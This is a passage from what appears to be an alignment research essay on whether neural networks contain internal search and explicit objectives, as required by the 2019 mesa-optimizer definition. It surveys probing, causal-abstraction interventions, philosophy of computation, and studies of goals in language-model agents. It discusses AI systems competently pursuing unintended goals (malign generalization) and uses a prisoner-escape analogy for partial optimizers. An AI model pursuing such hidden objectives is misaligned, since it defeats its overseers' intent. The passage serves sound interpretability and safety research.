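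*Clarifying mesa-optimization* similarly sets aside whether transformers "truly" optimize and asks whether they can make the kind of long-term plans that might lead to catastrophe. That may be the better question for someone worried about catastrophe. But a planner can run the same algorithm whether its goals are modest or dangerous, so the answer wouldn't tell us which networks search.

### Counting candidates

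Another response is to treat search as a matter of degree, measured by the number of candidates, and accept that the classifier searches a little. NicholasKees and janus suggest a scale on which a process that finds a solution in a space of 2ᴺ candidates does N bits of optimization. Choosing between two options is worth one bit, and each doubling of the options adds another. The cat, dog and bird classifier does about 1.6 bits, and a DQN with 18 actions does about 4.2.

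This measure gives implausible results when comparing different kinds of system. The chess network with 1,968 outputs does nearly 11 bits in a single pass. Ruoss and colleagues compared their programs with AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, running 400 simulations per move. If each simulation counts as one candidate, AlphaZero does fewer than 9 bits, so the network that only fills in a list of scores would count as searching more than the program that explores future positions.

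One could count the size of the whole space, as NicholasKees and janus do, instead of the options a system examines. But then the measure no longer describes the process. Finding a particular solution to the eight queens puzzle among more than four billion possible boards is worth about 32 bits, whether a program tests boards one by one or follows a recipe that puts the queens in the right rows without testing anything. NicholasKees and janus treat the number of bits as a starting point for asking where the bits come from, and the answer is entirely different for these two programs.

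For some algorithms, it isn't clear what to count as a candidate. Dai and Du describe a model that labels the items in a sequence, which could mark each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. It scores every label at every position and every pair of neighbouring labels, and the best labelling is the one with the highest total. With 10 possible labels and 20 words, there are 10²⁰ labellings. The Viterbi algorithm is guaranteed to find the best one in roughly 2,000 steps, although it builds only a tiny fraction of them. It works through the sentence from left to right and, for each label the current word could have, keeps only the highest-scoring labelling of the words so far that ends in that label. Depending on how we count, it considers 10²⁰ candidates, about 2,000, or just the 10 partial labellings that it keeps at each word.

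Search may still come in degrees, and some researchers think there is only a continuum between search and heuristics. But the number of candidates is a poor measure of where a system lies on that continuum.

### Is a loose definition harmless?

One could also accept that such a classifier counts as searching. Many useful terms have borderline cases, and researchers who study search in neural networks are unlikely to confuse an image classifier with a chess engine.

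The definition's looseness matters for the arguments that rest on it. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an online version of the second part of the 2019 paper, considers when training is likely to produce a network that optimizes. It says that for many current models, which take far more computation to train than to run, it seems best if training does most of the optimization and leaves behind "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". Games such as Go and chess are different, because the best programs for them also search while they play. If a final argmax were enough for search, networks of heuristics would be mesa-optimizers too, and the paper could not contrast the two.

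A loose definition could also mislead people who inspect networks. *malign generalization without internal search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a simulated lunar lander that follows three fixed rules. If it detects red ground to the left, it runs its left thruster at 45% and its right thruster at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it swaps these numbers, and if the red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35%. The lander could head for a red crater instead of a blue landing pad without comparing options. According to the post, one can always invent an objective that such an agent maximizes, but doing so causes more confusion than clarity. An inspection method that looked for an objective and a search inside the lander would fail.

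Hubinger disagreed in the comments, at least about a more capable agent that uses similar rules to choose which complicated subroutine to run, such as one for proving a theorem. He thought it natural to call this optimization with an objective that changes from case to case, and he expected such an objective to be fairly easy to find. Another commenter replied that if an objective is nothing but special cases, one might as well describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of the outputs that its source code produces. That description is true but adds nothing to the source code. Hubinger's reading is more convincing where a subroutine compares options, which the lander's three rules do not do.

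On AXRP, Hubinger gave another reason for a precise definition. He said researchers need to be able to ask how likely a training process is to produce an optimizer, which is hard "if you don't know what an optimizer looks like". The loose definition makes this question uninteresting, because designers give a classifier its scoring layer before training begins. Even a network with random weights would already be searching, so training could not have produced the search.

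## What would count as a candidate inside a network?

Suppose a trained network does the same job as the route program. It receives a map with three routes to the station and names the shortest. If it does this by comparing the routes, its activations must represent the river route even when it answers "through the town".

The 2019 definition gives no test for this. The five conditions below are a synthesis from research on search, on neural networks and on the philosophy of computation, and no single source lists them. A pattern of activations represents a candidate if:

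- it stands for a whole option, such as the river route, and not just for a feature of the map;
- it is present even when the network chooses something else;
- the network keeps it distinct from the patterns for other options;
- changing it changes how the option does in the comparison;
- the network processes it with the same machinery as the alternatives.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three related criteria for representation in general. A pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. A network that represents the length of the river route could therefore represent that length incorrectly and choose badly.

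### Whole options

A researcher could train a probe to read the streets of the river route from the network's activations. But the activations also contain information about the map, so a powerful probe could compute the route itself. Using a simpler probe reduces this risk. As a further check, the researcher can train the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does equally well there, its success is not evidence of anything the trained network has learned.

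"Whole" has to mean a whole member of whatever set the network searches. That member doesn't have to be a complete solution, since A* and Wirth's program for the eight queens puzzle compare unfinished ones. In a Sokoban network, a candidate might be a segment of a path, and in a language model that writes verse, it might be a word that could end the next line.

### Options that the network rejects

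The rejected options are more informative than the chosen one, which will show up in the activations anyway because the network has to output it. A nonzero output probability isn't enough to make an option a candidate, because softmax gives every option one. Logits of 5, 1 and −3, for example, become probabilities of about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. If a nonzero probability were enough, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 50,000 candidates for every token it wrote, and the candidates of the chess network with 1,968 outputs would include illegal moves. The probabilities also don't show whether the network compared any options while computing them.

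When a model spreads probability evenly over several possible next tokens, the choice between them may have little to do with the problem it is solving. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) examined the predictions that QwQ-32B, a language model trained to reason, made while solving mathematics problems. When the model was uncertain about the next token, the likely options were mostly prepositions or punctuation marks.

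They also studied Coconut, a method for training language models to reason in vectors instead of words. The model feeds its last vector back in as its next input, and Coconut's designers reported that these vectors hold several lines of reasoning at once. One test task gives facts such as "every dax is a wug", "every dax is a zug" and "every wug is a blicket", and asks whether Rex, who is a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. A model that explores several paths should represent both "wug" and "zug" after the first step, although no fact continues from "zug". In a version of GPT-2 that had learned ordinary language before its Coconut training, the final answer dominated from the start, and the model scored 99% with or without the vectors. Small models trained from scratch on a simpler version of the task did represent wrong next steps alongside the right one, and removing the vectors from a two-layer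 one cut its accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared Coconut with a control model that had the same training schedule but used fixed, learned tokens instead of feeding its vectors back. The pattern others had taken for a search through the graph appeared in both models, and removing the extra steps changed the accuracy of each by only 0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic problems, the vectors seldom showed more than one intermediate result, yet removing them cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. Aswal and colleagues point out that a model holding several candidates must represent competing wrong ones at the same time, but even on the graph task, most of the probability was on options that lead to the right answer.

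If a model answers "yes" in some runs and "no" in others, it may still have considered only one answer in each run. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore uses the intermediate steps to distinguish early commitment to one answer from continued competition between several.

### Telling the options apart

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use "superposition" for a vector that holds several possible continuations. In interpretability research, the word more often means that a network stores features in overlapping directions, which lets it represent more features than it has dimensions. This overlap makes candidates hard to count.

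Suppose a network represents three routes using only two numbers. It uses the direction (1, 0) for the bridge, (0, 1) for the river and (0.6, 0.8) for the town. The activations (0.6, 0.8) could then represent the town route alone, or the bridge at strength 0.6 together with the river at strength 0.8. Probes that take the dot product with each direction return 0.6 for the bridge, 0.8 for the river and 1 for the town, which might suggest that all three are present. Later layers receive the same two numbers in every case, so this vector alone can't show whether there are one, two or three candidates.

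The assumption that only a few features are active at a time favours the town alone, but it might fail when a network is comparing options. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two directions usually overlap less than these two do, but these networks also have many more features to store. A researcher would have better evidence that two candidates are distinct if they could remove one without changing the other or its score.

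### Changing a candidate

According to *Searching for Search (old)*, an early draft of the 2022 post *Searching for Search* by NicholasKees and janus, a network that considers a future state should have a causal chain from the activations that represent the state to those that represent the action. Causal interventions can test this, but only if the researcher predicts the right effect.

On the original map, the town route is the shortest at 7 kilometres, and the river route is next at 8. If a network compares all three routes, deleting the river route from it would not change its answer, and neither would shortening the river route to 7.5. An experimenter who watched only the answer might conclude that the river route was never a candidate. But deleting the town route, or shortening the river route to 6, should change the answer to "river".

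A switch to "river" doesn't prove a comparison either, because the intervention may merely have pushed the output towards "river". The evidence is stronger if the effect depends on the alternatives. For example, a network that compares routes should choose a river route of 6 kilometres over a town route of 7, but not over a town route of 5.

### The same machinery

The route program uses the same line of code to add up the length of each of the three routes. NicholasKees and janus thought training might be less likely to produce a search that evaluates candidates in several layers of a transformer, since each layer would need its own copy of the evaluation function. Within a layer, however, the same weights apply at every position in the text, so candidates at different positions could share one copy of the function.

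To test for shared machinery, a researcher could damage one component and check whether all the routes' scores become wrong in the same way. This test can mislead if the component does something general, such as keeping activations within a certain range, because damaging it would affect everything.

This is the only one of the five conditions that clearly excludes the cat, dog and bird classifier. The classifier's logits stand for whole labels, are present when the network chooses another label, are distinct, and change the comparison when they are changed. But each label has its own pair of weights, so the classifier fails this condition. The condition is also the easiest to dispute, because a network could learn one rule for measuring bridges and another for measuring river paths, and still compare the results.

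### Candidates that are not solutions

NicholasKees and janus argue that a learned search may not contain anything that looks like a possible answer. Handwritten programs list solutions and evaluate them, but people often search a smaller space. Chess masters remember a common group of pawns as one unit instead of remembering where each pawn stands. This helps them with positions from real games but not with random ones, because their units don't cover most of the ways pieces could be arranged. Some chess concepts are even more abstract. A "pin", in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it, is the same concept wherever it occurs on the board.

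A network that searched in such a compressed space would have fewer options, and a larger share of them would be good. Its candidates would be combinations of its own concepts, and a researcher looking for board positions might not recognize them. According to NicholasKees and janus, the more a network compresses a representation, the harder that representation should be to distinguish from noise.

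A search can also run over constraints, which are conditions that any solution must meet. Someone planning a long journey can work out, before considering much else, that they need to book a flight and get to the airport, and this holds for most destinations. In chess, the constraints might be threats. Suppose the opponent threatens both to take a knight and to give checkmate. A network could represent the two threats, score them by seriousness, select the checkmate and output the only move that prevents it. It would have generated, scored and selected candidates, but those candidates would be threats rather than moves. A researcher who probed for alternative moves would find none and might wrongly conclude that the network had not searched.

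NicholasKees and janus warn about this kind of mistake. A researcher may want to know whether a network proposes candidates, but linear probes test only whether it proposes them in a format the probes can read. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the network proposes none. A positive result can also mislead. Other researchers had trained probes to read "king safety" from the chess program AlphaZero, but such a probe might be detecting a closely related property, the number of pieces on the board. Intervening is also difficult, because it is unclear how to make a network treat the king as safe without changing much else that it represents about the position.

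### Rocks and walls

If candidates can take any form, a researcher may try different ways of translating activations into candidates until one fits, and risks always finding one that does. Philosophers encountered this mapping problem when they asked what makes a physical object count as running a program.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. Chalmers (1996) explains the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, using a machine that alternates between states A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, so it is in a different range of states in each of the seven minutes. If we label the first, third, fifth and seventh ranges A and the others B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA,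 as the machine does. With other labels, the same rock would count as listing three routes, comparing them and picking the shortest.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block this conclusion. His deeper objection was that something is a computation only relative to someone who interprets it as one.

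Chalmers replied that a system that implements a machine must also behave correctly in situations that do not arise. If the machine would go from state C to state D, the rock would have to do the same if it were ever in C, but Putnam's labels cover only what actually happened. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every such object implements the trace of a program's run. A trace isn't enough to identify a search, because the route program differs from the program with a stored answer only in what it would do on another map.

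But Chalmers also showed that his requirement is easier to meet than it seems. Suppose a system keeps a record of all its inputs. Each history of inputs then leaves it in a different state, and we can label that state with the state an automaton would be in after the same inputs. If we add a dial that stays where it is put, the system implements every automaton that has the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, a device with these two parts that always outputs zero would implement a program that checks whether a number is prime and then outputs zero in either case.

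To avoid this, Chalmers turned to machines whose states have several independently variable parts, and required each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The labels must work for every combination of the parts' states. A system could still meet these requirements trivially if every part recorded the previous state of all the others, but a system with three parts would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in 100 steps. Chalmers wanted to exclude even such impossible systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but left the details open.

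His solution supports the conditions that candidates should be distinct and share machinery. But it is too strict for neural networks, which rarely keep separate things in separate places. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether both pairs match. Researchers could not find the intermediate results, such as "the first pair matches", in separate groups of neurons, but they did find them after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the same vectors with a different set of axes.

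### Matching an algorithm to a network

This approach is called causal abstraction. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be using, matches each of its variables to some part of the activations, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. In the route example, one variable would be the length of the river route. The researcher runs the network on the original map, where the town route is shortest at 7 kilometres, and on a second map, where the river route is 5 kilometres long. They then copy the activations thought to represent the river route's length from the second run into the first. With the same change, the algorithm would output "river". If the network does too, and its outputs keep matching the algorithm's over many pairs of maps, the match between variables and activations is good.

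Since the variable may be spread over many neurons, the researcher first applies a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, which rewrites the activations h as an equally long list of new numbers. They replace the relevant numbers and convert the list back:

new h = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with some entries replaced).

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions. The first two are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. The other two are that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible output, and that the network is large enough, with its layers in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

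The second assumption plays the same part as the input record in Chalmers's argument. If the activations identify the input, φ can act as a lookup table, matching what the algorithm would do with activations that make the network give the same answer. A network that had memorized the shortest route for every map would therefore match the route program, which compares three candidates. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. Researchers who allow only simple maps may miss information that the network stores in a complicated way, but if they allow every map, they learn nothing from a match.

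The problem also arose in their experiments, including one in which small networks learned to judge whether two pairs of items show the same relation. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, as earlier work had found. With flexible maps, it was almost perfect in every layer, and even networks with random weights matched more than 80% of the time.

In another experiment, language models completed sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to "Juana". The algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks one. Flexible maps matched it perfectly to models with random weights. They also matched it to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which could not do the task. One larger model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly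 from the beginning. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and training the maps did not always find one. The match with an algorithm that starts by copying its first input stayed at about 50%, or chance level, probably because the maps were still not flexible enough.

### Restricting the map

In the experiment with names, linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely, and came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. This suggests that linear maps are more informative, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

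A later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. It tested a rule that no English speaker follows, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A language model has directions that separate men from women, and other directions that make it prefer plural verbs. A linear map that was almost purely a rotation could combine a direction of each kind, so that copying the subject's gender from one sentence to another changed the verb. The model seemed to follow the rule, but the experimenters had created the link.

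The same can happen with a more plausible algorithm. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one. With the same kind of map, the researchers found a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to represent the carried one, and altering it changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when they removed its two dimensions, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes make up for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model did not need the variable. A false candidate could arise in the same way. One direction might record that the map shows a river and another might make the answer "river" more likely, even if the network never compared the routes.

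It also helps to test a map on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different sets of names for training and testing, the match broke down, showing that the map had adapted to particular names. Geiger and colleagues consider this kind of generalization essential. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any map connects the two, since the map lets someone control the network. But they think a good explanation should usually also predict what the network will do in new situations, and a map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to do that. For the route network, a researcher could find the three candidates using road maps with every road open, then close the town route and check, without adjusting the alignment map, whether the network chooses the better of the two remaining routes.

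## What would count as an objective inside a network?

Finding the bridge, town and river routes in a network's activations would not show that the network searches, because searching also requires scoring them. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition requires the system to represent its objective function explicitly, but they don't explain what makes a representation explicit.

In the route program, this description could fit either the totals (9, 7 and 8 kilometres) that the program stores while it runs or the line of code that adds up the lengths. The definition refers to the line of code, since an objective function is a rule for giving scores. But the program carries out this rule without looking it up anywhere.

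In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) argued that representing a rule is different from executing it. A rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch", but it represents nothing. To count as having an objective, a system should need an identifiable part that computes scores, and its choice should depend on those scores. Requiring the system to represent its objective as a rule it can consult is less reasonable, because the route program would then have no objective.

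### Three ways to favour the shorter route

In the late 1980s, researchers who saw the mind as a program that manipulates symbols and those who modelled it as a neural network argued over whether people represent beliefs and rules explicitly. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, held that people's idea of explicit representation comes from written language. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, lists the four properties of words that Kirsh had in mind: they have a definite location, they keep their meaning when moved, their meaning is determinate, and a reader grasps it directly. Kirsh gave priority to the last, and held that information is explicit to the extent that a system can get at it quickly. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" stand for the same number, but most readers have to calculate to get it from the phrase.

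On this view, explicitness is a matter of degree and depends on what has to extract the information. In a network, what matters is how easily later layers can extract it. The next layer may be able to recover a score spread over 500 activations with a single dot product, even if no researcher has found the right direction.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains the distinction with Dennett's example of a pocket calculator. The calculator explicitly represents the numbers someone types in and the answer it displays. A system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from its explicit representations. The rules of arithmetic are neither explicit nor implicit in the calculator, which stores no statement that 2 + 2 = 4. The calculator represents them tacitly,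 because its engineers built the circuits to produce the right answers.

A network could favour short routes in ways that roughly match these three kinds:

- **A stored score.** The activations contain the river route's total of 8 kilometres, and a later layer compares it with the other totals.
- **An unused score.** The activations contain the lengths of the route's stretches, but no layer adds them up. Or a layer does add them up, and nothing that affects the choice uses the result. The network then needs some other way of choosing.
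- **A built-in preference.** No activation stands for a route's length, but the computation runs in such a way that shorter routes win.

Only the stored score clearly meets the 2019 definition. Steiner's criticism of Kirsh helps explain why the unused score doesn't. A definition based on ease of access treats information that a system could access the same as information it does access. Steiner instead requires a distinct physical structure whose function at that moment is to carry the information. The structure may share neurons with others, as long as they don't overlap completely. He therefore doesn't count what a network stores in its weights as explicit if the same weights store many other things. By his standard, a network's scores could be explicit even though the rule that produces them is not.

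### A race between two routes

Built-in preferences are the hardest to classify. Suppose a network has one unit for each square of a map, and two routes lead from the start to the goal, one taking 3 steps and the other 5. The unit at the start switches on, and at every tick the signal spreads from each active square to the next squares along the open routes. The goal's unit records the direction of the first signal to reach it and ignores any later arrivals.

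| Tick | Signal on the 3-step route | Signal on the 5-step route | Recorded choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First square | First square | None |
| 2 | Second square | Second square | None |
| 3 | Goal | Third square | 3-step route |
| 4 | Already arrived | Fourth square | 3-step route |
| 5 | Already arrived | Goal | 3-step route |

The network selects the shorter route, although none of its activations represents either route's length (3 or 5) and no step compares two numbers. When it makes the selection, the other signal is still two steps from the goal, so the network has not yet computed that route's length or even determined that it leads to the goal. An observer could work out the lengths by timing when the signals arrive, but the network doesn't record those times.

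Information about length is still present in a sense that Cummins describes. His example is a program that diagnoses circuit faults and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. If it is checking the capacitors, the power supply must be fine, even if no entry in its memory records this. Cummins calls such information control-implicit. Similarly, the arrival of a signal at the goal in the race implies that no shorter route exists.

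The race seems to involve some evaluation, since arrival time serves as a score. Breadth-first search, a standard textbook algorithm, also finds shortest paths by exploring everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on, without needing to calculate the length of any path. Other quantities could also serve as scores, as the strength of an activation may in a network that plays Sokoban. But the race doesn't contain the explicit objective function that the 2019 definition requires.

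The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the objective. In the route program, a programmer can replace kilometres with minutes, or reverse a sign to get the longest route. To make the race favour quick routes, someone would have to slow the signal on difficult ground. If one square of the 3-step route took four ticks to cross instead of one, that route's signal would arrive at tick 6 and lose. The race has no sign to reverse, and making the last arrival win would require some way to tell when every signal had arrived.

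A built-in preference can also be hard to locate. Dennett reported that a designer of a chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in that program expressed such a goal. To show how this could happen, Cummins imagined a program that considers its least valuable pieces first and moves on to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. If its evaluation function rewards aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will reach the queen too soon, even though nothing in the function refers to bringing the queen out early. In another version, the program has weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them to draw the queen out. Cummins remarks that early queen deployment is then really the opponent's goal.

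### A score that nothing uses

Being able to read a value from a network does not prove that the network uses it to evaluate candidates. Some chess networks have two outputs, one that scores the possible moves and one that estimates the probability of winning. Both use features computed by shared layers, but each has its own final layers, so deleting the final layers for the win probability leaves the move scores unchanged. Search software outside the network may use both outputs, but within a forward pass neither output is used to compute the other.

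The two outputs can still agree closely. Suppose one of the shared features is active when the opponent's queen is unprotected, and training has connected it both to a high score for capturing the queen and to a high probability of winning. The feature then causes both the capture and the high estimate. An observer who saw that the network captures queens when the estimated probability of winning is high might wrongly conclude that the estimate causes the capture.

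The same problem affects probes. A researcher might train a probe to estimate, from the network's activations, the chance of winning after each legal move. In a strong network, the chosen move would usually have one of the highest estimates because strong networks choose good moves. This would be true whether the network compared the estimates, followed heuristics or computed the estimates only after settling on a move. In a value-based agent such as a DQN, by contrast, the estimates determine the action directly.

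### Changing one score

To find out whether a network uses a score, a researcher can change the score of one alternative, leave everything else alone and see whether the network's choice changes accordingly. In the route network, this means changing the activations that seem to hold the river route's total without changing those that represent its streets. If the network compares totals and picks the lowest, the results should be as follows.

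| Intervention | Bridge | Town | River | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 8 | Town |
| Lower the river total by 2 | 9 | 7 | 6 | River |
| Lower the river total by 0.5 | 9 | 7 | 7.5 | Town |
| Lower every total by 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | Town |
| Raise the town total by 13 | 9 | 20 | 8 | River |

If the totals are only a by-product, the answer should be "town" in every row. The rows where the answer should stay the same help rule out the possibility that the intervention merely pushes the output towards "river".

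A negative result is weaker evidence, because the network may have a second way to get the total, or there may be no total to change. In the race, the equivalent intervention is to delay the signal on the shorter route by three ticks, which makes the longer route win. A researcher looking only for numbers would not think to try this.

A positive result shows that the choice depends on the scores. But an ordinary classifier gives a positive result too, so it also matters whether the same machinery evaluates every candidate.

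### Fixed and supplied objectives

The route program could let its user choose each time whether to minimize kilometres or minutes. It would have a method for finding the best option, but no objective until the user chose one. Whether the 2019 definition covers such a system is disputed.

In an online forum discussion about whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, is a mesa-optimizer, one commenter objected to the idea that an optimizer must always pursue the same objective. Gradient descent minimizes whatever function a programmer gives it, and without a function it does nothing. Yet it is Hubinger and colleagues' main example of a base optimizer. The commenter concluded that GPT-4 should also count as an optimizer while it is carrying out a prompt that asks it to optimize something.

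Another commenter replied that "gradient descent" can mean two things. In general, it is a procedure with two inputs, the network f to be improved and the objective o:

GD(f, o).

During a training run, however, the objective stays the same, which leaves a procedure with one input:

GDₒ(f).

According to this commenter, the 2019 paper is about procedures of the second kind, because it uses the terms "the base objective" and "the mesa-objective" as if each system had exactly one. The commenter considered it a substantial assumption that trained networks have fixed objectives, and thought GPT-4 doesn't have one.

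The definition's wording supports the first commenter, since it requires an objective function within the system but doesn't specify how long it must stay there. The second commenter is right that the paper's later arguments, about what a network will pursue in unfamiliar situations, depend on something more permanent. The simplest solution is to separate the question of whether a network searches on a given input from whether it pursues the same objective on other inputs. A network searches on a given input if it scores candidates by some objective and selects among them, wherever the objective came from.

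The distinction also affects where researchers should look for the objective. Weights don't change between inputs, so if the input supplies the objective, the activations must carry it. A fixed objective can be part of the weights, in which case the activations may contain only the scores it produces.

### Barnett's objections

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett argued that people clearly fail to meet the 2019 definition. This would be a problem for the definition, because people are supposed to be the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, with natural selection as the training process. Barnett thought that most human optimization is implicit. In the discussion below his post, he said that a person making a decision usually considers at most three or four alternatives, so heuristics have already ruled out most of the options. He also saw little reason to believe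 that the brain compares these alternatives against an explicit objective.

One commenter asked why an objective stored in the connections of a neural network should not count as explicit. Barnett answered that information is explicit if it is easy to extract, and he predicted that nobody would easily extract a coherent reward function from a brain. This resembles Kirsh's account, except that Kirsh meant how easily the system itself can get the information, while Barnett had an outside investigator in mind. A brain could constantly use a score that no neuroscientist can find, so the difficulty of extracting an objective doesn't show that people lack one.

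Another reply was that people sometimes do optimize explicitly, for example when they try to get out of debt. The commenter compared three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escaping, Carol would leave if she found an open door, and Bob lives like Carol except that he spends about an hour a day working on an escape. A prison architect should worry about Bob almost as much as about Alice. The commenter concluded that optimization matters if it explains a substantial part of a system's behaviour, even if it doesn't explain all of it. So a definition of search may fit best when applied to particular episodes or parts of a system.

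Barnett's other objection was that a network can competently pursue the wrong thing without internal search. He described an agent in a simple game where going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. The agent could follow the wall until it sees a key and then move towards it, although an observer might think it was comparing plans by how many keys they yield. The only selection would be the final operation that picks the highest-scoring action.

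His lunar lander in *malign generalization without internal search* works similarly, switching between three thruster rules according to where it detects red ground. It has a target, which a programmer could change by replacing "red" with "blue" in the rules. But it doesn't score landing sites or flight paths, so a researcher has no score to raise. A system can therefore have a target without having an evaluation function.

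Barnett proposed describing the problem only by its results, without referring to optimizers. One reply defended the narrower idea because, if the most worrying models do search internally, researchers may be able to separate them into parts, either by design or with tools for inspecting networks. A co-author of the 2019 paper was willing to give up the claim that agents are optimizers, but expected solutions to come from a specific view of how agents are structured.

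A narrow definition is worth keeping as a guide for interpretability research because researchers can use it to look for candidates, scores and a comparison, and to predict what should happen when they change a score. "Pursues the wrong thing" describes behaviour and gives no such guidance. But the definition doesn't justify concluding that a network without an explicit objective has no target, as the lander shows.

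### A goal decoded from a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a text version of a grid with walls, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares in size. It wrote out some reasoning and then moved one square towards a goal. The prompt gave the goal's position, so the objective was supplied rather than fixed.

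The researchers trained probes to predict what was in each square. On 11 by 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer predicted 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurry and often marked several squares around the goal as the goal, but the top prediction for the goal was on average less than two squares away from it, even on the largest grids.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests that some mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal.

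Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the written reasoning and 66.5% from those recorded after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Longer plans were harder to decode. The decoder got the first five moves all right at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

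These results are evidence that the activations carry a target and some information about upcoming moves, but not that the network evaluates candidates. The decoder learned to predict the moves that the model went on to make, so it could recover at most one plan, not the alternatives. The map probes also did not find scores for the four possible moves. The positions of the agent and the goal are enough to calculate which move brings them closer, but this doesn't show that the network calculates it. A rule such as "move towards the goal" would also produce many moves that fit the decoded map. This rule is always enough on grids without walls, where all of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 66.6% on the most maze-like grids.

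The model's behaviour with keys also suggests that something besides the supplied goal influenced its moves. When the researchers added a useless key to a grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. They conjectured that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That could be a built-in preference, but we can't tell from these figures whether the model scored moves towards the key higher or followed a rule about keys.

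The researchers also ran preliminary interventions, patching in activations from grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model output its move. Patching every layer at the text of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so the effect shows that the model's moves depend on the positions of the agent and the goal. It doesn't show that the model compares moves. Showing that would require finding a score for each move and changing one score while the map stays the same.

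## Can one parallel pass over many options be a search, or must it proceed in steps?

The route program calculates the lengths of its three routes one after another. It could instead give each route to a separate processor, then compare the totals and return the same answer. Whether it would still be searching depends on whether a search has to proceed in steps. This matters for neural networks because each layer processes many things at once, and a forward pass has a limited number of layers.

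We can distinguish three procedures. In one-shot scoring, a system starts with a complete list of options, scores them all and picks the best, as the route program and a classifier do. In expansion, it starts with one or a few options and uses them to produce more, so each round determines what the next round considers. Breadth-first search works this way. In expansion with abandonment, it also drops options that turn out badly, as Wirth's program for the eight queens puzzle does.

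The definition by Hubinger and colleagues leaves open whether a search can score all its options in one parallel pass or must proceed in steps. On AXRP, Hubinger described a model that has a large space of things and tries to "look over those things and select them according to some criterion". Scoring them all in one pass fits this description.

Other definitions do include steps. The post *searching for searching for search* defines search as generating initial sets of options, using them to generate new sets, and repeating this until a single action remains. The post's author considered this definition too broad to help find search in a network. It may not even exclude one-shot scoring, because the post lists selecting as one of the possible steps, and picking the shortest of three routes could count as one round of selecting.

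### A network that merges sets

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) connected by links (edges). The edges in these graphs run one way and never form loops. The network receives the edges in random order, a start and a goal, and must output the next vertex on a path to the goal in a single forward pass. In one example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. From 8 one can go to 3 or 4, but only 3 leads to 6.

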